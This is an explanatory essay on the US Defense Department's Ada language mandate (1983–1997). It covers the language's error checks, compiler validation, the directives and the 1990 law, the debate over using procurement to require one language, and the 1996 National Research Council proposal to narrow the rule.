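# The US Ada programming language mandate and government purchasing as a lever for safer software

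## What Ada was and what the Pentagon required

Ada is a programming language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s, mainly for the computers inside its weapons. It has an unusually large number of checks for programming errors, some before a program runs and others while it runs. Between 1983 and 1997 the department required Ada for much of its new software unless an exception applied, and in 1990 Congress passed a law to the same effect. The policies and the law are together usually called the Ada mandate.

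The mandate is an example of using procurement (government purchasing and the conditions that contracts place on suppliers) to change how an industry builds its products. Whether suppliers go along depends a good deal on the buyer share, the part of a supplier's or a market's sales that goes to one customer. It also depends on the cost premium, the additional money or time a safer design takes, or the performance it loses, compared with the ordinary one.

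### The software problem of the early 1970s

Between 1968 and 1973, the total cost of the Defense Department's computer systems rose by 51 percent, even though hardware was becoming much cheaper. That figure appears in *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council review of the Ada policy, done at the department's request. Officials at the time saw the increase as a sign of trouble in software development. Some people have argued that the money simply bought systems that did more, and the total alone isn't enough to tell who was right.

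One visible part of the trouble was the number of programming languages in use. Programmers write source code in one of these languages, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular machine. The Army, Navy and Air Force had each developed their own languages, and so had individual contractors. Many other systems were written in assembly language, which follows the instructions of a single type of processor. Nobody ever made a thorough count, so the usual estimate of at least 450 general-purpose languages and dialects is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

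Each language needed its own compiler, tools and trained staff. With so few users per language, good tools were not worth the cost of building, and programmers could not easily move between projects. In many cases, only the company that had written a system could maintain or change it.

This mattered because most of the money was spent on changes. Kramer and McDonald (1984), in *Ada Joint Program Office Objectives and Progress*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, described military systems that often stayed in service for more than 20 years and typically needed changes several times a year. They estimated that as much as 80 percent of a system's cost came after delivery. The sensible figure to watch was therefore the life-cycle cost, meaning the total cost of developing, maintaining and changing a system until its retirement.

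The problem was largest in embedded systems, which are computers that help control the larger machines they are built into, such as missiles or aircraft. According to the National Research Council, these systems accounted for more than half of the department's software costs in 1973.

### From a list of approved languages to a new one

In 1975 the department formed a High Order Language Working Group to decide what it needed from a programming language and to find a minimal set of languages that met those needs. (A high-order language lets the programmer write in words and formulas, which a compiler translates into machine instructions.) The first rules came in a directive of April 1976, which required defence projects to pick a high-order language from an approved set or show that something else would be better value for money. The directive also put one organisation in charge of each approved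 language. An interim list issued that November contained seven languages, including Fortran, Cobol and the Air Force's Jovial.

Nobody regarded the list as a lasting solution, because the department had concluded that no existing language met the requirements for embedded systems. The working group had meanwhile started writing down those requirements. Its first draft, Strawman, went out for comment in 1975, followed by the successively firmer Woodenman, Tinman and Ironman. The services, companies and universities commented on the drafts. The final version, Steelman, dates from June 1978 and is available at *Steelman On-Line*.

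The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the department's research arm, ran an international competition to design a language that met the requirements. Seventeen bidders responded. Four received contracts for a preliminary design: CII Honeywell Bull, Intermetrics, SofTech and SRI, according to AdaCore's *Timeline of Ada*, a history by a company that sells Ada tools. In April 1978 the department narrowed the field to Intermetrics and Honeywell Bull, and in 1979 it chose the Honeywell Bull design. It named the language after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about programs for Charles Babbage's planned computing machine.

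The first reference manual appeared in July 1980, and on 10 December the department made Ada a military standard. Two days later it set up the Ada Joint Program Office, which managed and supported the language until 1998. The office also wanted civilian recognition, partly to prevent any single interest group from shaping the language to its own needs. The American National Standards Institute, which oversees voluntary industrial standards, canvassed 96 parties. Only four were dissatisfied with the manual, and six did not vote. After revisions, the institute approved the language on 17 February 1983. Programmers call that version Ada 83 to distinguish it from its successor, Ada 95.

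### How Ada catches errors

A small example shows the kind of mistake that Ada's designers had in mind. Suppose that a program keeps ten sensor readings in an array, which is a row of numbered slots in memory. The slots run from 0 to 9, but a bug somewhere else in the program produces the slot number 10. In Ada the relevant lines might be:

```ada
Readings : array (0 .. 9) of Integer;
Slot     : Integer := Next_Slot;    -- the bug makes this 10

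Readings (Slot) := 250;             -- run-time error: CONSTRAINT_ERROR
```

The same thing in C, a language with far fewer built-in checks, would be:

```c
int readings[10];                   /* slots 0 to 9 */
int slot = next_slot();             /* the bug makes this 10 */

readings[slot] = 250;               /* writes past the end of the array */
```

The Ada compiler adds a check just before the last line. If the slot number is out of range, the program skips the write and raises an error called `CONSTRAINT_ERROR`. Control then passes to a handler, which is code the programmer has written for such cases. If there is no handler, the program stops. C has no such check, so the number 250 typically overwrites whatever is stored next to the array, which might be the aircraft's altitude. The program continues with a corrupted value, and the fault may only appear much later and in a different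 place.

Reporting an error where it happens helps programmers find the mistake, often during testing, and gives them a defined way to recover from it. An error message in flight does little for safety if nobody has planned for it, and a guidance computer that halts has also failed. Detection and recovery are most valuable in high-assurance software, where a failure would be so serious that the customer demands strong evidence of correct behaviour.

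The array check happens at run time because the slot number is unknown until then. Ada compilers catch many other mistakes at compile time, while they translate the source code. Most of these checks depend on strong typing. Every piece of data in a program has a type, such as whole number or text, and under strong typing the compiler rejects any operation that mixes types without an explicit conversion. An Ada programmer can also declare two separate types that are stored identically in memory. If heights in feet and heights in metres are separate types, a line that adds one to the other does not compile.

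In large programs, two teams can also make inconsistent assumptions about how their parts fit together. Ada deals with this by splitting a module into a specification and a body. The specification, or interface, lists what other parts of the program may use, and with what types. The body holds the code that does the work. A team can write the specification first, and the compiler can check everyone else's code against it before the body exists. The National Research Council credited this arrangement with reducing rework. It also pointed out that C and its successor C++ have "back doors" through which outside code can reach a module's internal variables. Java, which was new at the time, also checked array bounds and enforced the separation between modules, as Ada did.

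These features made Ada compilers hard to build. A compiler had to keep track of types across separately compiled modules and generate the run-time checks, which take up memory and processor time. Ada also includes services that an operating system normally provides, such as running several tasks at once and responding to signals from hardware. Compiler makers had to supply these services in an extra layer of software and adapt it to each new operating system. Compilers fit for serious work did not appear until several years after 1980, and the National Research Council described the early ones as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". C compilers were much easier to build and usually came out first for a new processor, while Ada compilers were often last.

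Staff also needed training, because few universities taught Ada and programmers used to looser languages had to learn to declare types and agree on interfaces before writing much code. In a 1986 passage that the National Research Council quoted, the computer scientist Fred Brooks predicted that switching to Ada would help most by causing organisations to train their programmers in modern design. If he was right, part of the extra cost was an investment in skills, and an organisation that adopted the language without the training would have missed most of the benefit.

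The obvious test of these features is whether the finished software has fewer errors. Engineers commonly measure this by the number of defects found per thousand lines of source code. This measure is imperfect because the result also depends on how hard people look for errors and on what they count as a line.

### What a validated compiler was

A written standard does not prevent dialects. Kramer and McDonald explained that with earlier languages, the compiler had in practice defined the language, so whenever two developers made different decisions, they created two versions. The Ada Joint Program Office therefore decided to test every compiler against the standard, a process it called validation. By the end of 1983, its official test suite contained more than 1,400 programs.

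The Ada Joint Program Office's *Validation Procedures and Guidelines* (1987), written for compiler companies and military program managers, describes how a company got its compiler certified. The company first obtained the test suite and ran it. It then sent the results to an official test facility with a signed declaration that its compiler conformed, settled any disputed tests and went through another round of testing on site. The certificate expired after a set period.

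To pass the tests, a compiler had to reject faulty programs as well as translate correct ones. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* on an Irvine Compiler Corporation compiler, which completed its tests in December 1989, describes six classes of test. In some, the compiler had to translate correct programs, which then ran and reported whether they had passed. In others, the programs contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to find every one. Another class used modules that did not fit together, and the system had to reject them before any of the code could run. The results applied only to the compiler version, computers and operating systems named in the report.

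The Ada Joint Program Office warned users that a validation certificate did not guarantee a compiler's suitability for any application and did not measure its efficiency or performance. Robert Dewar, a compiler author at New York University, argued in 1996 that the tests did assess some aspects of quality, such as whether a compiler covered the full language and handled its difficult rules correctly. But he said a compiler could pass all of them and still be a poor product, for instance because it was too slow or could not cope with large programs.

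The certificate was even further from being a judgement on the software that a contractor delivered. A validated compiler will faithfully translate a program that steers a missile in the wrong direction, as long as the program follows Ada's rules. Through validation, the department could check that the compiler included the language's protections, but it needed other evidence to determine whether a given weapon was safe.

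### The 1983 policy

Before the Department of Defense made Ada compulsory, Congress called on it in the Authorization Act for 1983 to make faster progress on the language and to limit the services' own variations. On 10 June 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Under Secretary of Defense for research and engineering, announced the new policy. He circulated it with the text of a directive, the department's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983).

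Under that text, Ada was to become the single common language for mission-critical applications, such as weapons, command and intelligence systems. The requirement applied from 1 January 1984 to programs entering advanced development and from 1 July 1984 to those entering full-scale engineering development, a later stage. Contractors could deliver only software compiled with a validated compiler. Projects already formally committed to another approved language could keep it.

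There were two main ways around the rule. The first was a waiver, which was written permission from a senior official to use another language on a project. A military service could grant one for a single system or subsystem after weighing the benefit to that system against the drawback of adding to the number of languages. A central board then had 30 days to overturn the decision. The second was to buy commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software, which is finished software sold on the open market. This needed no waiver as long as nobody expected to modify it.

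The timetable was ambitious. *Ada Compiler Status and Assoc'd DoD Policy* (Rowley, 1983), a post to an internet discussion group, reported that the first production-quality compiler, from the ROLM Corporation, had passed validation only that same month. A reply, *Ada in six months????* (ded, 1983), said that the announcement was probably a trial balloon and that the dates had little chance of holding. By the end of the year, three compilers had been validated, one of them from a New York University project meant to prove that the language could be implemented.

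Officially, the department was confident in Ada. In a report to Congress, the Department of Defense (1984) listed thirty systems that would use the language within three years, including a field artillery data system and the MK 50 torpedo. But it cautioned in the same report that Ada would mainly affect coding, which was a small part of the cost of mission-critical software, and that other work such as design and testing was still largely manual.

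The sceptics were closer to right. Supporting tools were immature, many contracts went ahead in other languages, and systems in Ada remained a minority. The legal basis of the 1983 policy also looks weak. The directive circulated that year was meant to cancel the 1976 list of approved languages, yet the department cancelled that list again in 1987. This suggests that the directive never formally took effect and that the policy rested on DeLauer's memorandum.

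### The 1987 directives

The department tried again with two directives in the spring of 1987. The Department of Defense's *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems* (1987), or Directive 3405.2, covered computers that formed part of a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), or Directive 3405.1, covered the development and support of all the department's software. Deputy Secretary William H. Taft IV signed Directive 3405.1 on 2 April, and it is usually what people mean by the Ada mandate.

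Directive 3405.1 required Ada as the single common language for intelligence systems, the command of military forces and anything that was an integral part of a weapon. This group overlaps with what the National Research Council's committee later called warfighting software, meaning weapon control, electronic warfare, real-time surveillance and battle management software with few commercial counterparts. Ada was also the rule for everything else, such as payroll and logistics, but a project could choose another approved language if that was more cost-effective over the life of the application.

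The list of approved languages had ten entries, including Ada, Cobol, Fortran and Pascal, but not C. Older systems could keep their existing language through deployment and maintenance, but not for a major upgrade, which the directive defined as redesigning or adding more than a third of the software.

Each service or agency now handled its own waivers. An application had to include analyses of life-cycle costs and of the risks to performance and schedule, and each waiver covered only one system or subsystem. Commercial off-the-shelf software still needed no waiver if the department neither modified nor maintained it. The directive ranked such software above all other options, including Ada, subject to an analysis of life-cycle costs. The mandate therefore applied to software written to order, and it gave companies selling finished products to the general public no reason to rewrite them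 in Ada.

### The 1990 law

Three years later Congress concluded that the change was taking too long. *Legislative Mandate for Ada*, a post by Michael Feldman (1990), reproduces the relevant part of the conference report, which explains how the House and Senate settled their differences over the bill. The negotiators wrote that the department still used too many other languages, which delayed the savings from Ada. They mentioned the language's internal checks, which inhibit errors in systems too large to check by hand, and the separation of interfaces from the code behind them. But they wrote mostly about saving money through shared training and reuse of tested parts, and about better control of rising costs. The passage does not mention safety in the sense of preventing accidents.

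The result was section 8092 of Public Law 101-511, the defence appropriations act for 1991. Under this section, "all Department of Defense software shall be written in the programming language Ada" after 1 June 1991. The requirement applied only "where cost effective", and an official designated by the Secretary of Defense could grant a special exemption.

The section did not define "cost effective". Under the 1987 directive, the comparison covered the whole life of an application, so the legal duty depended on a forecast of maintenance costs many years ahead, made before anyone had written the software. Suppose that a hypothetical payroll system would cost $10 million to write in Cobol and $12 million in Ada, and that maintenance would then cost $20 million in Cobol and $15 million in Ada. Ada would cost more to write, but its lifetime total would be $27 million, compared with $30 million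 for Cobol. If maintenance in Ada came to $19 million instead, its total would rise to $31 million and Cobol would be cheaper. Another question was whether to count costs for the project or for the whole department, since a comparison limited to a single project leaves out what a common language saves on tools and training elsewhere.

Feldman noticed the problem immediately and suggested that it might be fun to discuss how big a loophole the phrase was. Read literally, the law was looser for weapons than the 1987 directive, which had no general cost exception for them and required a waiver.

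The law had a modest effect on written policy. The GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the department regarded the law as reinforcing its existing policy. The department told the services this in a memorandum of 24 June 1991, more than three weeks after the requirement had begun. The clearest change was in the Navy, which had required Ada only in weapon systems and now extended the rule to information systems. The Army and Air Force believed they already complied. The services' rules on waivers still differed.

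By then the separate directive on weapon systems was no longer in force. Linda Brown (1997), an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wrote that it was cancelled on 23 February 1991, when a general instruction on buying defence systems replaced it. Directive 3405.1 stayed in force until 29 April 1997, when Assistant Secretary Emmett Paige ended the Ada requirement in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997). The memorandum made the choice of language an engineering decision for each system.

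## The arguments for and against a single required language

Few people on either side of this argument thought Ada was a bad language. In July 1996 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents most US aerospace companies, prepared a statement for the National Research Council's committee. The association said that all its members had benefited greatly from Ada's support for good engineering, including lower error rates, but it asked the Defense Department to end the mandate. Garlington (1996) posted the full text to an internet discussion group as *AIA Position on Ada*.

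Supporters of the mandate wanted the buyer to choose one language in advance for everyone, while critics wanted to leave the choice to the people building each system. The committee wanted to keep the rule only for warfighting software, and it gave some of the best arguments on both sides.

### Sharing tools, training and staff

The oldest argument for a single language is about coordination. Managers choosing a language for their own project consider how it benefits that project, but they have little reason to consider the burden that one more language places on everyone else. Each choice can be sensible for its project, and the Defense Department can still end up with hundreds of languages, as it did in the 1970s.

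Congress's negotiators relied on this reasoning in the explanatory passage behind section 8092, reposted in *Re: Ada Law* (Feldman, 1993). They expected savings from shared training, and they expected the law to push the department to catalogue and reuse finished software. They also believed that commercial use of Ada was growing tremendously and that the department could benefit by extending its mandate. They wanted the law to remove any doubt about a full move to Ada, particularly outside weapon systems. Critics later said that a special military requirement made the least sense for non-weapon software, because payroll and logistics programs have many commercial equivalents.

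The Air Force had already gone further than the department as a whole. On 7 August 1990 Lloyd Mosemann, a deputy assistant secretary, made Ada the single language for all the service's new and upgraded software. *AF Ada waivers* (dgray, 1992), a post by an Air Force lieutenant who handled the paperwork, reproduces the policy. Mosemann described Ada as "a proven technology that facilitates software engineering, reducing risk and lifecycle costs". He ranked reusing or modifying existing Ada code first, commercial off-the-shelf software second and writing new Ada code third. The department's 1987 directive had ranked off-the-shelf software first. Under a policy like Mosemann's, each Ada program adds to the code that later projects can reuse, so the benefits should grow as more projects comply.

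Boeing followed similar reasoning without any law. Its suppliers had used many languages in the software for the 757 and 767 airliners, which made it difficult to apply common standards. In 1985 its commercial aircraft group began looking for a preferred language, and it chose Ada after consulting several key suppliers. The company then met with its suppliers over several years to evaluate compilers and prepare staff. According to a Boeing manager cited by the National Research Council, 60 percent of the systems on the later 777 used Ada, and these accounted for 70 percent of the lines of code. Boeing's example shows that a large buyer can find a common language worthwhile for commercial reasons. But Boeing was buying for one family of products, and it preferred Ada without requiring it. C was the other main language in new software for the 777.

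The Aerospace Industries Association agreed that the department had an interest in avoiding hundreds of languages. But it argued that by the 1990s the commercial market would reduce the number without help, and that going from hundreds to several was virtually as good as going from hundreds to one. Arithmetic supports the second point, since if each of 450 languages cost the same to support, cutting the number to five would save 99 percent as much as cutting it to one.

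However, that sum covers only the fixed cost of supporting each language. If projects were spread evenly over the five languages, two projects picked at random would share a language only about one time in five, which would make it harder to move programmers and code between projects. The association's argument is therefore much stronger for the cost of compilers than for the savings from sharing staff and reusing code.

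The number of languages did fall. The National Research Council found that most new defence software was written in Ada or one of a few other languages, but it doubted how much of this was due to the mandate. Market forces had also reduced the variety. C was the department's second most widely used language, although it had never been on the approved list, and the computer industry was introducing fewer new types of processor, so there were fewer assembly languages. The council also saw signs of a new, market-driven proliferation of specialised languages. A survey of 455 active languages classed 115 as fourth-generation languages, which are highly specialised tools for jobs such as building database applications.

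### Who pays for maintenance

Another argument for the mandate concerned how the department divided its budgets. A critic had written that if Ada were manifestly better, there would be no need to enforce it. Munck (1996) replied in *Re: Ada policy enforcement* that the largest software costs came in maintenance and upgrades, and that Ada programmers were generally somewhat more expensive. He added that in any significant system, the people responsible for the cost of writing the software were never the people responsible for the cost of maintaining it.

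Economists call this a split incentive. In the hypothetical payroll system described earlier, writing the software in Cobol saved $2 million but added $5 million to the maintenance bill. A manager whose superiors look only at the first figure will pick Cobol, even if everyone agrees that Ada is cheaper overall. This is a good answer to Munck's opponent, because a language can be better for the department and still be a poor choice for the manager who makes the decision.

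Competition between suppliers made the problem worse. The National Research Council observed that the department still bought largely one system at a time and compared bids mainly on the cost of developing that system. Buyers paid less attention to assurance and adaptability, which are hard to quantify. Bidders could therefore offer "cheap but fragile" solutions, such as immature commercial software for controlling industrial processes. A company that included the extra cost of a sturdier design in its bid risked losing the contract. If the buyer imposes the same requirement on all bidders, they all have to include that cost, so it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage.

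Garlington, who wrote from a Lockheed Martin address, said that nobody inside or outside the department had worked out how to make contractors pay for problems that appeared later. The department certifies a system as correct before accepting it, so it is hard to show afterwards that the system was incorrect. A contractor can also hardly be liable for the cost of maintaining software that it isn't allowed to maintain. In his account, the department promoted common technologies such as Ada instead of solving this problem. When he wrote, the department was withdrawing these requirements, and he had seen no one propose a replacement. He expected purchase costs to fall and less maintenance to be done.

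The association's proposal dealt with only part of the problem. Each project, or family of projects, would choose its language through a trade study, a structured comparison of the options. Developers, maintainers and testers would advise on the decision, and the government's program office would record the reasons. The study would cover life-cycle costs, the quality and price of tools, and the scope for using commercial products or parts of an existing system. A joint team from government and industry would spend up to six months writing guidance on how to do such studies.

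Mosemann's policy already had a similar requirement. To get a waiver, an Air Force project had to compare the costs of development, maintenance, training and replacement over the life of the system, or over ten years if its lifespan was unknown. It also had to include a statement on maintainability from the organisation that would maintain the software. But the Air Force assumed Ada unless the analysis favoured something else, while the association wanted "no presumption in favor of any particular language". Forecasts of maintenance costs are uncertain enough that this starting assumption will often decide which language is chosen.

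The association admitted that some managers in government and industry might ignore life-cycle concerns under pressure. It also said the fear that projects would neglect these costs once they no longer had to use Ada was "not groundless." Although guidance on trade studies would help managers who wanted to make a good decision but didn't know how, it would do little about those who understood the long-term costs and had no reason to care.

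The mandate didn't change managers' incentives. A manager who had to use Ada could still save money by cutting back on design or testing. The National Research Council concluded that the policy needed positive incentives to work and lacked them. It also noted that successful Ada projects had usually chosen the language for sound technical and economic reasons, and that choosing it merely to satisfy the policy did not guarantee success.

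Critics also made an argument about life-cycle costs. Software that stays in service for decades needs compilers, tools and trained programmers throughout, and even a well-written program can become expensive to maintain if few companies still support its language. The association considered this support as important as the qualities of the language, and it pointed out that Ada was still mainly a niche language for defence. It thought the department would probably get all the savings it expected only if Ada won wider commercial acceptance and a major vendor such as IBM or HP promoted it.

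### Buyers who could not judge software

A simple rule can also protect a buyer who has trouble telling good software from bad. The National Research Council accepted that many defence organisations and contractors would choose well if free to do so, but it worried about the others. Program managers' staff often did not know enough about software to disqualify an inadequate bid, so an open policy could leave the department worse off than requiring Ada in critical applications.

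The shortage dated back to at least 1987, when the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on technical matters, found that the department lacked adequate career paths for software professionals. The board advised planning to live with the shortage rather than assuming it could be solved. Cutbacks in the early 1990s then appear to have sent many software experts into industry. Checking whether a program is in Ada takes very little skill compared with judging whether its design will survive 20 years of modifications.

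But the same officials had to apply the rule, and the National Research Council found that people in charge of software mandates who don't know enough about software tend to interpret them narrowly. Its main example was tools for building graphical user interfaces, which let a designer lay out windows, menus and buttons on the screen instead of programming each one by hand. Projects often rejected some of these tools simply because they were not written in Ada or did not generate Ada code. The committee counted these rejections among the poor decisions that the policy had caused, since other solutions offered significant improvements.

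Some of the rejections rested on a misunderstanding. Several people who gave presentations to the committee thought that any commercial product used with an Ada program also had to be written in Ada. The directive had never required this for finished commercial software that the department did not modify or maintain, and an Ada program can call a product written in another language if there is an interface between them.

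The damage such decisions did is hard to determine, because the committee relied on briefings and testimony and gave no count of the rejected tools or estimate of the cost. The example is also stronger evidence against the breadth of the mandate than against requiring Ada in a missile's guidance system, where there are few commercial tools to reject. Still, it weakens the argument about expertise, because officials who cannot judge software may also be unable to recognise when a rule about software doesn't apply.

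### Whether process matters more than language

Many experts thought the department was regulating the wrong thing. The National Research Council heard repeatedly that the programming language matters, but less than a thorough understanding of what the system must do, a mature process for planning, reviewing and testing the work, and a good architecture (the division of the system into parts and the connections between them).

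The committee used COCOMO 2.0, a statistical model that estimates the cost of a software project from its size and working conditions, to show how much process matters. For a program of 300,000 lines, a project with a bad process will often take more than 1.3 times as long as one with a good process, cost more than twice as much and deliver more than five times as many defects.

The model's process factors include the team's experience with the type of application, cooperation between buyers, users and developers, and how far the team has dealt with the main technical risks before full-scale production. An organisation could comply fully with the language mandate and still do badly on all of these.

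These estimates give a sense of scale, but they compare good practice with bad, so a company that already works reasonably well has less to gain. They also come from a model rather than an experiment. The National Research Council reported that the model was calibrated on data from 65 projects and that its cost estimates came within 25 percent of the actual cost 60 percent of the time. The estimates do not show that the effect of language is small, since at least one comparison of Ada with C found a difference in defects about as large as the estimated effects.

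In the same model, a language can affect costs indirectly, through the team's experience and the quality of its tools. Everything else being equal, a team with two months or less of experience in its language and tools costs about 1.5 times as much as a team with six years. Very poor tools raise costs by a factor of 1.6 compared with very good ones. Both sides can use these figures. A common defence language lets programmers build up years of experience and take it from one military project to the next. A popular commercial language usually has better tools and more people who already know it.

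The committee also thought it could be misleading to treat the development process as independent of language. Ada's compiler could check specifications early, so a team could build a basic version of the system and improve it in stages, with less risk of discovering late that the parts did not fit. Ada's standard tools also tracked dependencies between modules. The committee believed many of these process improvements had been impractical in languages without such support.

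In 1986, Fred Brooks predicted that Ada would make a substantial difference within ten years, mainly through the training it prompted rather than through its features or programming tools. The National Research Council quoted him as having foreseen its own conclusion that Ada had helped mainly by supporting better processes and architectures. The match is rather loose, because the council's committee thought that some of the benefit came from the language and its tools.

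Brooks's argument, if correct, could support either side. A supporter could say that the mandate made companies provide the training when nothing else had. A critic could answer that the department should have paid for the training without requiring a language. Experience at a NASA software laboratory gives the critic some support. Fortran teams there adopted a code-reuse method from Ada projects and made comparable savings, although the Ada programs still had fewer defects.

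Supporters of the mandate knew that process mattered. The congressional negotiators called Ada's encouragement of software engineering "fundamental" and wrote that many practitioners saw engineering discipline as the only feasible way to control costs. They treated the language requirement as a means to that end. By the 1990s the department had a more direct means in the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for rating how well an organisation manages software development, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had developed with the department's support. A buyer could now ask about a supplier's process directly, which weakened the case for using the language as a stand-in for it.

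### The 1994 turn to performance requirements

In 1994 the critics gained support from a much broader change in procurement. On 29 June Defense Secretary William Perry signed a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), telling the services to use performance specifications, which state what a product has to do and leave the detailed design to the contractor. Military specifications, by contrast, often prescribe in detail how a supplier must make a product. If a performance specification was not practicable, buyers were to use a non-government standard. They could use military specifications and standards only as "a last resort, with an appropriate waiver".

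Perry wanted the department to have better access to commercial technology. He said that the old specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business, which led to higher costs, slower responses and outdated technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) noted that the department had already been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success.

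Ada was a military standard, MIL-STD-1815A. The mandate required projects to get a waiver to avoid using Ada, while Perry's policy required them to get a waiver to impose a military standard. This caused enough confusion that Noel Longuemare, the acting under secretary for acquisition and technology, and Emmett Paige issued a clarification on 26 August. It said that the two policies did not conflict, because Ada was also a federal, an American and an international standard, and contracts could refer to it by any of those names. Bassman (1994) posted the text in *Re: Original source for MIL-STD-SDD requested*.

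This argument addressed the wording of Perry's memorandum better than its purpose. A contract that names a programming language tells the supplier how to build the product, whichever standard defines the language. Longuemare and Paige also gave substantive reasons, writing that Ada had features that uniquely supported real-time and safety-critical systems and that it had reduced support costs. A contractor could still propose another language as part of its best practices, but had to prove that the total life-cycle cost would be lower than with Ada.

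The clarification also repeated that the department preferred commercial off-the-shelf software wherever it met the requirements. Aharonian (1994), in *Paige's How To Get An Automatic Ada Waiver memo*, objected that the two officials had not defined the term. A contractor could build most of a system from commercial C libraries and argue that the Ada rule barely applied. Robert Eachus replied in the same discussion that the department did define it, as existing software that the vendor supports. Richard Riehle then described Navy sites that built large applications with commercial database products and called the results off the shelf. Dewar reasonably answered that a new program written in a database language is still a new program, even if its compiler was bought commercially. But Riehle's account suggests that some offices disagreed, and the department's growing preference for commercial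 products gave them more opportunities to treat such programs as off the shelf.

Two years later the association applied Perry's principle to Ada. It argued that the choice of a programming language is usually an implementation detail and should be left to the supplier. Developers could weigh it along with everything else, as they do when deciding whether to use commercial hardware.

However, performance requirements work best when the buyer can check them. An army can test a radio's range before paying for it, but it cannot test a million-line program for every rare fault or measure at delivery what a modification will cost in 15 years. Supporters wanted Ada to reduce both faults and modification costs, and a rule about how to build the software was partly a substitute for measurements that nobody could make. The association made some allowance for this by suggesting that the guidance on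 trade studies might treat safety-critical systems, flight-critical systems and very large programs as special cases.

### Where the two sides disagreed about the facts

Some of the dispute is about how much freedom suppliers should have, which evidence will not settle, but much of it is factual. The arguments about maintenance budgets and fragile bids hold only if Ada software had fewer defects, or cost less over its lifetime, than the software that projects would otherwise have bought. If it did not, the benefits of sharing are the only remaining argument for the mandate.

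Those benefits depend on whether projects followed the rule, since a common language saves little if most projects use other languages. The association had many reports that the waiver process was costly and disruptive, which would be hard to justify if it also failed to keep other languages out. The size of the department's purchases also matters. Congress expected to benefit from growing commercial use of Ada, while the association thought the language was still largely confined to defence and that its tools were more expensive as a result.

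The two sides also disagreed about what repeal would do. Supporters of the mandate feared that vendors would reduce their support for Ada and that projects would stop thinking about maintenance. The association called such people "doomsayers". It expected the market to keep Ada in use for large embedded systems, and said Ada would be a strong contender for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft then in its early stages.

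## The 1996 proposal to narrow the rule and the 1997 decision to end it

In 1996 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge of the Ada policy, asked the National Research Council to review it. The council's committee advised the Defense Department to keep requiring Ada for warfighting software, stop requiring it for everything else, and spend about $15 million a year supporting the language. If the department would not spend the money, the committee said, it should end the requirement altogether.

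The department paid for the study. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, chaired the committee of twelve. The National Research Council listed two members from companies that sold Ada products: Tucker Taft of Intermetrics and Walker Royce of Rational Software. Taft had also led the team that designed Ada 95, according to Route Fifty's *Ada helps churn out less-buggy code* (1999).

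Both companies had an interest in the outcome because more than half of the proposed money was for developing tools. But the committee also wanted to end the requirement for a large part of the department's software, and it thought Ada was unlikely to grow much beyond defence. Ralph Crafts, a vice president of the Ada vendor OC Systems, called the report "a public relations/publicity disaster for the Ada community", according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges*.

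### Where the committee wanted to keep Ada

The National Research Council compared Ada with other languages, mainly C and C++, on seven criteria, including ease of change and the quality of the tools. For warfighting software, it found that Ada's strongest advantages were its suitability for high-assurance work with strict time limits, the Defense Department's pool of Ada programmers, and the department's network of contractors who knew both the language and the weapons. Ada's other advantages were moderate, and the department would have to spend money just to keep Ada's general-purpose tools level with those of other languages. For office systems and logistics, the council found other languages stronger because they had more programmers, better tools and many more finished products.

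The department had already invested in the programmers and contractors. By 1996 its weapons contained more than 50 million lines of Ada, and the committee thought that an adversary would find it expensive to build up comparable software and skills. The case for requiring Ada was therefore partly a result of the department having required it for years. A buyer with no such investment would have to judge a language mostly on its technical merits, and the committee admitted that its data on Ada's merits were incomplete.

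Under the committee's proposal, a project would have to use Ada only if its software met all of these conditions:

- It was warfighting software.
- The department would direct its maintenance.
- It was critical to the mission or had more than 10,000 lines of code.
- No better ready-made solution existed.
- No analysis of life-cycle costs justified using another language.

To count as warfighting software, a program had to have few commercial counterparts and also need higher quality than commercial software could offer, such as the ability to keep working under attack. This group was much narrower than the "mission-critical" applications the 1983 policy covered. It left out training simulators, diagnostic equipment and much of intelligence analysis, which commercial databases could handle. The department called the recommendations "thoughtful" but told reporters that it would have to define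 warfighting software better.

The maintenance condition exempted finished parts that a supplier would keep maintaining, such as the committee's example of an altimeter bought as a commercial item. If the department had insisted on Ada inside such parts, it would have lost access to many products sold to both civilian and military customers. However, the committee wanted the rule to cover software that contractors maintained under the department's direction, because it feared that contractors would otherwise bring back a multitude of languages.

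The 10,000-line threshold was meant to spare small projects from paperwork that added little value. The committee acknowledged that it had no data to support the number, but its members agreed that 3,000 lines was too low and 30,000 too high. A smaller program still had to be written in Ada if the mission's success depended on that program.

Ready-made solutions included commercial products, other existing software and fourth-generation languages. The 1987 directive already ranked commercial products above Ada, but the committee said the policy gave Ada precedence and blamed it for delays and poor choices.

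The condition on life-cycle costs was the same as in the existing policy, so it still depended on uncertain forecasts of maintenance costs.

The committee also wrote its advice into the department's draft of a new directive. The edited version, the National Academies' *DOD Draft Software Management Policy Directive*, added that the Ada requirement applied only to new or re-engineered code, so existing programs in other languages could stay as they were.

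### Subsystems and the 95 percent rule

The existing policy expected every part of a system to be written in Ada. The National Research Council thought this was too crude for large military systems. In Aegis, the Navy's combat system for ships, the Council suggested that Ada might be the best choice for the subsystems that control the weapons, while commercial products in other languages might be better for managing and displaying data.

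Deciding separately for each of the ship's subsystems avoids two mistakes. Requiring Ada throughout the ship means rewriting software that is already on the market, while exempting the whole ship removes Ada's checks from the software that steers the missiles. Separate decisions also make the rule easier to accept, because a project no longer has to argue for an exemption to buy an ordinary database.

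In a subsystem that met the conditions, at least 95 percent of the code had to be in Ada. In a program of 200,000 lines, this would leave up to 10,000 lines for other languages. Programmers often need a small amount of code in another language to connect components or make a slow part run faster, and the committee didn't want them to have to ask for permission each time. The committee again used its judgement to set the figure, and considered 90 percent too low and 98 percent too high.

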